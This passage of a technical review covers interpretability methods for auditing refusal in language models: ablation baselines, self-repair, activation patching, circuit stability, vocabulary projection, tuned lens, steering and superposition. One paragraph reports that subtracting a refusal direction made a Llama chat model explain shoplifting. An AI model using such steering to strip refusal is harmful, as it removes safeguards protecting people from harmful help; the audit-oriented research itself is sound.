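- The constant component has an activation of 5 on every input and adds 5 to the refusal logit.
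- The detector has an activation of 4 on harmful inputs and 0 on harmless ones, and adds its activation to the refusal logit.
- The flipping component has an activation of 3 on half of the inputs and −3 on the rest, whether or not they are harmful. A later layer ignores the sign and adds 3 to the refusal logit either way.

The table gives the average fall in the refusal logit on a harmful request.

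| Component | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resampling ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipping | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Zero ablation ranks the constant component first, mean ablation ranks the flipping component first, and resampling ablation ranks the detector first. Only the detector distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Mean ablation ranks the flipping component too high because it sets the component to its average value, zero, which the component never takes in normal use.

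*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the damage that the replacement value itself causes in later layers, either by imitating another input or by putting the model in a state that never arose in training. All the damage from ablating the constant and flipping components is spoofing. The paper's method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. That constant is 5 for the constant component and 3 or −3 for the flipping component, so only the detector would still count as important.

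On indirect object identification in the smallest GPT-2, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median attention head or MLP block, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. If the argument for optimal ablation is right, most of the importance that the standard methods measured came from the replacement values. One practical consequence, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), is that a reduced model has to keep more components to perform well with zero ablation.

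Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a nearly identical prompt that lacks the relevant information. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resampling ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation needs well-matched pairs of prompts, which they note are hard to construct for more general behaviors. Refusal is probably such a behavior, since changing "bomb" to "cake" in a request changes its topic as well as its harmfulness.

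### Redundancy and self-repair

If either of two components can trigger a refusal on its own, ablating only one does not prevent the refusal, so an analyst who tests them individually would conclude that neither matters. Li and colleagues' repeated searches guard against this mistake. Redundancy may be a normal product of training. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) discusses a theoretical result that training on hierarchically structured data spreads predictive power over several components, so others can compensate if one is lost.

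McGrath and colleagues found compensation of this kind in a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and measured each layer's importance by unembedding and by ablation. Ablating a layer should lower the answer's logit by at least as much as the unembedding measure suggests, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it lowered the logit by less. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the model's preferred answer, and some later MLP layers that normally lower that answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

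This is usually called self-repair, which suggests that backup components switch on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is present even without ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for over half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then weakened the signal from these neurons in steps until it reversed, rather than deleting it. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. Component B in the earlier example likewise subtracts $2a$ whether or not anyone ablates A, and ablation only reveals the subtraction. On this account, zero, mean and resampling ablation each change the signal by an amount that the researcher doesn't choose and that varies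 from prompt to prompt.

The evidence comes from one task with one-word answers, and Ahmad and colleagues tested only components with words about truth or falsity among the tokens they most promote or most suppress. Even among these readable components, some had no effect on the answer in the intact model and others pushed against the correct one, so a fitting list of tokens doesn't guarantee the expected causal role.

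Compensation can also take several forms at once. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one at a time, from Pythia-410M, a small model. Backup heads contributed more and more, while heads that normally suppress copied tokens almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backup heads didn't reproduce the backup response, so those backup heads must have been responding to other effects of the removal.

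Training can change how much a model compensates for an ablated component. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair for one attention head grew as researchers fine-tuned a model on indirect object identification. If safety training does the same for refusal, ablation would understate a component's importance more in the aligned model than in the base model, so the two scores wouldn't be comparable. Spoofing inflates ablation scores instead, so it can be hard to know whether a score is too high or too low.

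### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

Patching has its own way of misleading people, especially when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only the third unit normally affects the output. The first varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output but is always zero. If we patch along a direction made of equal parts of the first two units, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output the network gives for input 5, even though neither of the patched units normally affects the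 output. The patch works by transferring part of the first unit's difference between the two runs to the second unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 on indirect object identification. Patching the whole hidden layer of the MLP in layer 8 strengthened the model's preference for the correct name by 8%, while patching a single trained direction inside that MLP weakened it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the effect dropped to 13.5%. Under the same check, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

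In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that the third unit of the toy network also fails the check, even though it is the unit that produces the output. Without its ignored part, a patch along that unit moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the MLP direction changed the model's answer on just 4.2% of prompts, while a direction they trained in the residual stream changed it on about 70%. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so three shifts of this size together would change the answer.

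The reply shows that the check can reject a good explanation, so failing it doesn't prove that a direction is spurious. But a successful patch still shows only that someone can change the model's behavior through a direction. An auditor needs other evidence that the model uses that direction when nobody is intervening. Patching only some of a layer's neurons could cause a similar problem. If two neurons normally cancel each other out, patching only one produces an effect that the pair never has in the intact model.

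### How stable the rankings are

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about one model. The study varied seven choices in the search for a circuit, including the ablation method and the measure of success, and took every option from a published implementation. It then converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the responsible part of the model and the circuit's size. For indirect object identification in the smallest GPT-2, 7,561 combinations of choices produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs of statements disagreed. About 48% of the statements attributed the behavior mainly to early layers and 44% mainly to late layers.

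Part of the disagreement is about circuit size, but when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were responsible. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the searches did better than chance, though not by as much as an auditor would hope.

Seemingly trivial choices can also change a circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) varied only the order in which a search algorithm tested the attention heads within each layer, and obtained substantially different circuits. With another algorithm, changing only the names in the prompts affected the result. Even a fixed circuit may reproduce the model's behavior well on some prompts and badly on others, which *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) calls "sample-wise variance".

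Other studies report stable results. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things, using three random seeds and different subsets of the data. The resulting circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means identical. Ablating the top 20 components cut accuracy to 2–11% in four models, while accuracy stayed above 80% for the reported control sets. In image classification, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reached an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 seeds with a method that declines to classify borderline components.

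These findings are compatible because a ranking can be stable when an analyst repeats the same procedure and still change when another analyst makes different reasonable choices. The 95% overlap between Chen and colleagues' sets of safety neurons shows stability when the same procedure is repeated. In Mahale's study, fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered the disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points, whereas fixing the measure of success lowered it by 13.8 points. Most of the evidence on the effect of analysts' choices comes from small models completing short texts, but these choices seem to matter for refusal too, since the two attribution methods in *Faithfulness to Refusal* selected largely different weights.

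### What "this component matters for refusal" means

The claim is only as strong as the experiment behind it:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating the component lowers refusals | On these prompts and with this baseline, refusal depends on the component's normal activity | Whether the component carries any information about harm |
| Ablating it changes nothing | The model can refuse without it | Whether it contributes when the model is intact |
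| Patching it into a less safe model raises refusals | Its activations can trigger refusal, given everything else in that model | Whether the safe model normally refuses by this route |
| Refusals change and the control behaviors don't | The effect is selective among the behaviors tested | What the component does to produce it |

A stronger claim needs several of these results together, with more than one baseline and with random components for comparison. Even then, the results would show how much refusal depends on a component, but not what the component does. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) observes that researchers in one sense already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because they have its weights and can calculate the result of any intervention, but they lack a description of those facts that people can understand.

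A model might refuse harmful requests through a chain of three components. The first detects a harmful request, the second carries the result to the end of the prompt, and the third promotes "sorry". Ablating any one of them would stop the refusals, so all three would get the same importance score. The top tokens in their vocabulary projections could still differ, and only the third component's would need to relate to refusal. Their different roles matter for safety because each component can fail in its own way. If the first recognizes harmful requests only in English, the model will comply with the same requests in other languages, and importance scores measured on English prompts would not reveal this.

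## What a vocabulary projection measures and what it misses

Projecting a component's output vector onto the vocabulary estimates its direct effect on the next token, so the method suits only the component in that chain that promotes "sorry". A neuron that influences refusal indirectly, such as by changing what a later attention head does, can have top tokens that are gibberish or suggest something unrelated. If this account is right, the neurons behind Chen and colleagues' ten lists may not work by promoting particular words, and the lists don't show that safety neurons are unusually hard to explain.

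### An estimate of the direct effect

Even as an estimate of the direct effect, the projection is approximate, because of the final normalization. Suppose a component has added the vector $c$ to the final stream $r$. The normalization divides by the spread of the stream's entries, which is $\sigma$ with the component in place and $\sigma'$ without it. Leaving out the fixed parts of the normalization, the component's true direct effect on the logits is

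$$W_U\frac{r}{\sigma} - W_U\frac{r-c}{\sigma'} = \frac{1}{\sigma}W_U c + \Big(\frac{1}{\sigma}-\frac{1}{\sigma'}\Big)W_U(r-c)$$

The first term on the right is the component's projection, divided by a constant. The projection leaves out the second term. The component also changes the divisor, which scales all the logits that the rest of the model has produced.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. On 1,000 passages, the projected effect on the correct next token was off by an average of 49% of the true effect's average size. They also made versions of GPT-2 that divide by a constant, by replacing one normalization at a time during fine-tuning. In those versions $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are equal, and the error was zero.

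An error of 49% is less serious than it sounds for someone reading top tokens, because the missing term only strengthens or weakens the prediction that the other components have already made. It doesn't favor any new tokens. The term matters most for components that do little besides strengthen or weaken that prediction.

### Entropy neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found a neuron of this kind in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. Training had penalized large weights, so they expected neurons with large weights to be useful. This neuron had the 15th-largest weights in the model, yet its projection was the flattest of all. The neuron changed every token's logit by nearly the same small amount, and adding the same amount to all logits doesn't change the softmax output. Judged by its projection, the neuron did almost nothing, and no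 later layer could use its output.

When the researchers increased the activation of what they called an entropy neuron, the residual stream vector became much longer. The final normalization then divided by a larger number, which brought the logits closer together. The ranking of the tokens hardly changed, but the entropy of the prediction (how evenly the probability is spread) rose.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, so the top token has a probability of 0.67. An entropy neuron then doubles the length of the stream by writing in a direction that $W_U$ ignores. Normalization halves the rest of the stream, so the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0. The top token's probability falls to 0.51, but the ranking stays the same. If the neuron writes at right angles to the stream, its output must be about 1.7 times as long as the stream to double the stream's length, which may be why these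 neurons need such large weights.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used singular value decomposition to sort the directions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream by how strongly the unembedding matrix $W_U$ responds to them. The response was close to zero for roughly the last dozen, even though $W_U$ turns 768 numbers into 50,257 and there is no obvious reason for any direction to have almost no effect. Six entropy neurons in the final layer wrote almost exclusively in those directions.

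They then fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, first letting the final normalization adjust and then holding its divisor constant. For 100 random neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, holding the divisor constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2 models with up to seven billion parameters.

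The neurons seem to help the model hedge. One of them slightly worsens GPT-2 Small's correct predictions but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active when text repeats and the next word looks obvious. Capping its activation on such text lowered the entropy by up to 70%. The mechanism may be more complicated, since Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases where raising an entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy.

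If entropy neurons work through normalization, they should stop working without it. Baroni and colleagues ablated three of them in three versions of GPT-2 Medium. The ablation clearly changed the prediction error of the original model, had a much smaller effect on a control model that was fine-tuned but kept LayerNorm (GPT-2's form of normalization), and had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning alone therefore explains part of the reduction in effect. The lack of any effect without LayerNorm is also almost mathematically guaranteed, because a last-layer neuron with a flat projection has no other way to affect the output. A more informative result is that the model without LayerNorm became overconfident, with its average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53, though the researchers suspect that other changes contributed.

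The normalization route needs no later layers, so Chen and colleagues' ten safety neurons, most of which sit near the end of the network, could still act through it. But it couldn't explain refusal by itself, because shrinking the logits doesn't change which token ranks first. It would affect the output only when the program samples tokens according to their probabilities. If the top token in the example opened a refusal, the program would sample it 51% of the time instead of 67%.

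### Messages to later layers

Neurons in earlier layers have many more ways to act without promoting words. Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons that switch attention heads off. A head divides its attention among the earlier positions in shares that add up to one. Heads often put most of their attention on the token that marks the beginning of the text, from which they copy very little. In the median head of GPT-2 Medium, the vector copied from that token is about 19 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A neuron that draws a head's attention to that token therefore keeps the head from contributing much.

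One neuron in layer 4 suppresses an attention head in layer 5. When the researchers removed the neuron's contribution to the head's input, the head attended less to the first token and produced a larger output. The neuron's effect on the next word depends entirely on what the head would otherwise have copied, so no fixed list of words can describe that effect.

The researchers found such neurons from the weights alone, by multiplying each output vector by a head's weights instead of by $W_U$. An analyst can do the same for any component that reads the stream, but there are many to check. In GPT-2 Medium, the layers after layer 4 contain about 300 attention heads and 78,000 neurons, and an analyst can't tell from the weights which of them matter on a given prompt.

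Information can also change form between layers. A later layer may read a fact from one direction and write its result in another, and $W_U$ may respond only to the second. Belrose and colleagues compared how the residual stream varies at different layers of Pythia 12B and found that the patterns grew less similar as the distance between layers increased, often with a sharp change at the end. In their GPT-Neo-2.7B example, the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top token was often the last input token in more than half of the layers. Someone using the logit lens to look for early signs of a refusal in those layers would mostly see tokens from the prompt.

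### The rest of the token list

Sometimes the projection is accurate, but the relevant tokens are at the bottom of the list, as they were for Yang and colleagues' neurons with negative activations. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) give an example in *Beyond Components*. They had GPT-2 Small complete sentences such as "So Mary is a very good athlete, isn't" with the right pronoun, and they split each attention head's output into fixed directions, each with its own activation. One direction in layer 9 has "his", "he" and "himself" among its top tokens. Its average activation is 0.115 when the answer is "he" and −0.453 when the answer is "she", so its main effect is to suppress masculine words in sentences about women.

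In models with gated neurons, such as Llama 2, the choice of which end of the list counts as the top is arbitrary. The term that the gate multiplies is proportional to the input, so if we reverse the signs of that term's weights and of the output vector, the neuron computes the same thing but its top and bottom tokens swap. The unpublished half of the list for Chen and colleagues' neurons is therefore as likely to be informative as the published half.

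Other neurons suppress tokens when their activation is positive. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons promoting a coherent set of tokens became more common from about the middle of the network, but suppressing neurons became far more numerous near the end. One suppressing neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, so its top tokens could be almost anything else in the vocabulary. The researchers found such neurons from the shape of the whole projection, in which a few tokens score far below the rest.

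The neurons that Stolfo and colleagues call token frequency neurons are even harder to recognize. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in text. One in Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This makes the model less confident, because Pythia tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur. The neuron acts directly on the logits, and its projection describes that effect correctly. But its role is visible only as a slight trend across the whole vocabulary, and its top tokens would probably be a mix of odd tokens.

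Rare tokens can also fill a list when a component hardly affects the logits, because sorting the vocabulary always puts some tokens first, even if every score is close to zero. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found this in Gemma 2 2B using a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few dictionary entries. Some entries lay largely in directions that $W_U$ maps close to zero. The tokens they promoted were typically "under-trained", meaning that they rarely appeared in the model's training data. Yet ablating some of these entries changed the entropy of the output much more than ablating random entries did. For the entry with the largest effect, most of the change disappeared when the researchers froze the final normalization. Ablating others had almost no effect, so an analyst can't tell from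 a list of junk tokens whether a component matters.

The logit lens has a related bias toward particular tokens, regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many passages and compared them with the model's average output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. If "sorry" ranks high in a middle layer on a harmful request, an analyst should check whether it also ranks high on unrelated text, such as a recipe.

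Models keep track of many things that no single word describes. Some of the entries that Sun and colleagues examined follow the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others seem to represent whatever the current topic is. In one passage, a pair of entries switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair switched between healthcare and a press conference. When the researchers steered the model with such pairs, a judge model could usually match the resulting text to examples from the same passage, and found only 2–5% of cases unclear. It found 53–80% unclear when the examples came from other passages. The researchers can't rule out that these entries have a general meaning nobody has recognized, but no fixed set of top tokens would describe how they behave. A safety mechanism could easily depend on something similar, such as whether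 the current request is still part of a fictional story.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to deal with the change of form between layers and the bias toward particular tokens. For each layer $\ell$, it translates the state into the form that the unembedding matrix expects:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents the average update from later layers, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's directions into those of the final layer. Training adjusts both to bring the tuned lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones, without changing the model.

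The resulting predictions were much less biased and more accurate than the logit lens's. They also seem to depend on information the model itself uses. The researchers found the directions in Pythia 410M that most affected the lens, then removed them from the model's own state at layer 18. Directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A lens trained on a base model also worked on its chat version, with no significant loss on conversations about helpfulness and harm. An auditor could therefore use one lens to compare a model before and after safety training.

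The lens's training goal also limits what it can show, because the lens learns what a state usually leads to, including the typical results of later layers' computation. If harmful requests nearly always end in "sorry", the lens can translate a middle layer's representation of harm into "sorry", even though only later layers compute the refusal. The lens could be wrong on an unusual prompt where those layers behave differently. It also applies the same translation to every state in a layer, so it can't show which later component will read a neuron's output, and its result is still a list of tokens. Newer readouts such as the Jacobian lens, which uses derivatives of the later layers, take a different approach to the same problem.

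### Predicting where steering works

A method that predicts the output better doesn't always guide interventions better. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether the plain logit lens could predict the success of steering. Steering means adding a direction to the residual stream to change what a model does. The main experiment used pairs of one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". For each pair, Billa subtracted the average state on prompts with the first answer from the average on prompts with the second. Adding this difference to the stream should make the second answer more likely.

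The predictor was the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranked the right answer first at a given layer. Across 24 pairs and five models, a pair's best score on this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. In Gemma-2-2B, the score reached 41% for continents, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.198. For "dangerous" and "safe", the lens never ranked the right answer first, and steering raised the probability by only 0.001.

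Ordinary probes were much less useful for choosing where to steer. On a second set of tasks, linear classifiers could recognize the target answer with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including the first. But for sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. Arithmetic was an exception, with increases of 0.113 and 0.130 respectively. In 2,304 dimensions, a classifier can find some way to separate two groups of prompts even if the model doesn't use that distinction.

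The tuned lens also chose worse layers than the logit lens for four of the five tasks. Steering at its chosen layer achieved 47% of the best possible effect on sequences and slightly lowered the target's probability on arithmetic. But on geography, the tuned lens picked the best layer, while the logit lens picked the last one, where steering barely worked. Billa's explanation is that the model reads the added direction through $W_U$ and the final normalization, with no learned translation in between. This explanation fits best near the end of the network, where most of the successful steering took place.

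These results support using projection for direct effects, but they provide less evidence about safety behaviors. Billa measured success as the probability of a single token, so $W_U$ determined both the prediction and the outcome. Part of the correlation also comes from pairs on which the lens and steering both failed completely. The correlation among pairs with lens scores above 10% was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, though it stayed above 0.8 in the other three models.

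Billa tested refusal in a one-billion-parameter chat version of Llama. Subtracting a refusal direction at layer 13 made the model explain how to shoplift, while subtracting one at layer 0 changed nothing. Across layers, the effect had a correlation of 0.945 with separability, which is how well the direction distinguished 40 harmful prompts from 40 harmless ones. Separability doesn't involve the vocabulary, so the experiment can't show that projection predicts where refusal can be steered.

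The refusal direction also worked from the middle layer onward. In two other small models, steering answers from "London" to "Paris" had no effect at the middle layer and worked only at later layers. Because the models differ, this is only weak evidence that refusal directions act through later layers while city-name directions act mostly on the output. Vocabulary projection would then be least informative about refusal, the behavior an auditor cares about.

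### A readable direction that doesn't choose the pronoun

A component can also have clear top tokens and play almost no part in the behavior they suggest. To find which directions GPT-2 Small needs for choosing a pronoun, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi gave each one a mask between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 kept the direction's normal activation, and a mask of 0 replaced it with the activation from a similar prompt with a different answer. They then trained the masks, pushing as many as possible toward 0 without changing the model's predictions much. They could prune about 97% of the directions while keeping the same prediction on 86% of prompts.

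One pruned direction in the last layer, with a mask of about 0.00001, has "herself", "her", "hers" and "She" among its top tokens. The table compares it with two directions that kept a mask of 1. Strength is a fixed number that the model multiplies by the activation, and the last two columns give the average product.

| Direction | Some of the top tokens | Strength | Push when the answer is "he" | Push when the answer is "she" |
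|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, head 7 (pruned) | herself, her, hers | 22.07 | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| Layer 10, head 9 | her, she, herself | 9.15 | −2.5 | 6.0 |
| Layer 9, head 7 | his, he, himself | 8.87 | 1.0 | −4.0 |

The pruned direction pushes toward feminine words more strongly than either of the others, but almost equally whether the sentence is about David or Mary. The direction in layer 10 is weaker, but its push changes by 8.5 between the two kinds of sentence, compared with 0.4 for the pruned direction. Replacing the activations of the gender directions that had high masks with their averages on the opposite kind of sentence, and also amplifying them, reversed nearly all of the model's choices.

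A pruned direction can still be active even if its mask is near zero. Like the constant component in the earlier comparison of baselines, it could look important under zero ablation but not under resampling ablation. Its top tokens correctly show which words it promotes, but only its activations on different prompts show that it doesn't affect which pronoun the model picks.

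## Polysemantic neurons, superposition and meaning held by groups

The projections discussed so far treat a single neuron or direction as the thing to interpret. But a network can store meanings in a way that doesn't line up with its neurons. A list of top tokens can then be uninformative even for a neuron that acts directly on the output. Researchers use three terms for this mismatch, and people often confuse them:

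| Term | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neuron | One neuron with several unrelated meanings | A neuron promotes both food words and closing brackets |
| Superposition | More features than dimensions | A two-dimensional space stores five features as overlapping directions |
| Distributed representation | One meaning spread over several neurons | Refusal depends on the combined output of 1,000 neurons |

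A feature here is a property that the model represents, usually as a direction. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, "harmful" and "in French". Harmful requests raise both neurons' activations, while French ones raise the first and lower the second. Both neurons are polysemantic and both features are distributed, but there is no superposition, because two dimensions have room for two features at right angles. An analyst can recover "harmful" by adding the activations and "in French" by subtracting the second from the first. A representation can also be distributed across neurons that are each readable, as when a hundred neurons promote "sorry" and nothing else.

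Whether the individual neurons in a group are interpretable depends on how the group represents meaning. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes two ways, using an old example about colored shapes. A network can have one neuron for green and another for square, and represent a green square by activating both, which Olah calls composition. Four neurons can also represent 16 colored shapes with the 16 possible patterns of on and off, which Olah regards as an extreme case of superposition. Each neuron is then active for an arbitrary half of the shapes and means nothing by itself. Reading neurons one at a time could work if refusal is a composition of features such as "weapon" and "asks for instructions", but it can't work if refusal is represented by a dense code like the second one.

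### How a network stores more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. Such a network takes a list $x$ of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list $h$, and tries to restore the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature. A feature's value is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training penalizes the squared error in $x'$, with more weight on the more important features.

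Without the ReLU, the best solution is to keep as many of the most important features as there are dimensions and drop the rest. With it, the network can store two features in a single number by giving them opposite signs, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then $h = 0.8$ and the network restores (0.8, 0). If only the second is active, at 0.5, then $h = -0.5$ and the network restores (0, 0.5), because the ReLU sets the negative output to zero. The method fails only when both are active. For example, (0.8, 0.5) gives $h = 0.3$, and the network restores (0.3, 0). If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, this happens on 0.25% of inputs.

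When features are this rare, occasional errors do less harm than dropping a feature altogether. Five equally important features in two dimensions form a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbors. An active feature then adds about 31% of its value (the cosine of 72 degrees) to each neighbor, an effect Elhage and colleagues call interference. A negative bias $b$ filters out much of this interference.

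They also trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When the features were active often, each neuron responded to one feature. When the features were rarely active, many neurons responded to several, often with a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for the others. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from its main feature, so an analyst who looks only at those will miss the other features. A list of top tokens could mislead in the same way.

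In the toy models, the most important features tended to get neurons of their own, which might give some hope for safety. But Chen and colleagues' safety training couldn't have created dedicated refusal neurons, since it only rescaled the activations of existing neurons, which already carried whatever mixtures of features the base model had learned. The toy results also don't show how much superposition a real language model contains. Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, and they say it is very unclear which findings carry over to real models.

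### A group that is readable when no member is

A simple calculation shows how a group of neurons can promote a refusal clearly while its members' top tokens look random. Take a stream of 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the sizes in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Assume that every token's row of the unembedding matrix has length one, that the row for "sorry" is the refusal direction $r$, and that the other rows point in random directions. Each neuron writes a little of the refusal direction plus noise:

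$$w_i = 0.02\,r + n_i$$

The noise $n_i$ has length one and a random direction, independent of every other neuron's. In a real network, the noise would be whatever else the neuron writes.

A random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions has a dot product with any fixed direction of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, in either direction. The refusal part gives "sorry" a score of 0.02, only 1.28 times this spread. About 10% of the other tokens exceed that by luck, so roughly 3,200 tokens outrank "sorry". Now let 20,000 of these neurons fire with equal activations of 1. The refusal parts all point the same way, so they grow in proportion to the number of neurons. The noise partly cancels and grows only with its square root:

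| | One neuron | Sum of 20,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "sorry" from the refusal parts | 0.02 | 400 |
| Typical noise in a token's score | 0.016 | 2.2 |
| Highest noise score in the vocabulary | about 0.065 | about 9 |

In the sum, "sorry" is far ahead of every other token. Summing just 30 neurons would nearly always put it first. About 3% of single neurons would have "sorry" in their top 30 tokens because noise happened to add to the signal, so someone who read ten neurons' lists would miss it about 70% of the time.

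The result depends heavily on the noise being independent across neurons. If a shared component gave the neurons' noise vectors an average correlation of 0.1, the highest noise score in the sum would be around 410, and "sorry" might no longer come first. The result also depends on the signs of the activations. If half of them were negative and the output vectors stayed the same, the refusal parts would cancel. Training can avoid this by matching the signs, as it did in Yang and colleagues' study of toxicity, where the neurons pushed weakly but consistently along one direction.

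It is not known whether Chen and colleagues' safety neurons work like this, but it would be easy to test. On a harmful request, a researcher could multiply each neuron's output vector by the change in its activation after safety training, add up the results for all 20,000 neurons, and project the sum onto the vocabulary. If refusal words ranked highest, the neurons would be readable as a group even though they are unreadable individually. If the list were still gibberish, the group would more likely be acting through later layers, in which case summing the outputs would not make the projection informative.

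### Splitting a neuron into vocabulary channels

For polysemantic neurons, the natural remedy is to separate the meanings. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, do this with a method called ROTATE, which uses only the model's weights. It relies on kurtosis, a measure of how far a few extreme values stand out from the rest. For token scores $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

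$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \mathrm{mean}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of zero. If ten of 32,000 tokens score ten standard deviations above the rest, the kurtosis rises to about 2.8. A vector that promotes only a handful of related tokens should therefore have high kurtosis. Avrahamy and colleagues checked this with neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

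ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector $w$ and looks for a vector $v$ of the same length that has high kurtosis but still points in a similar direction. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(W_U v)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much kurtosis counts against similarity. The method gets $v$ by reflecting $w$ in a learned mirror plane, which preserves its length. Each result is a "vocabulary channel".

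Repeated searches tend to find the same channel again. After each search, ROTATE therefore masks the tokens that stand out most, so they no longer count toward the kurtosis, then restarts from the original vector. The researchers ran 50 rounds for each vector. They also masked known glitch tokens from the start, because these barely trained tokens have such extreme scores that the search would otherwise keep returning to them.

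One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B illustrates the result. When its activation is positive, its channels promote words such as "negative" and "positive", along with dashes and symbols that close blocks of code. When the activation is negative, they promote "until", "wait" and "wasn't", so no single label covers both sets.

To test the channels, the researchers had a language model describe each one from its top tokens and the texts that activated it most. Another prompt then produced 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel counted as faithful if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more. For comparison, they took the sparse autoencoder features most closely aligned with each neuron and described them in two ways. ROTATE scored 0.46 to 0.71, and the autoencoder baselines 0.33 to 0.49:

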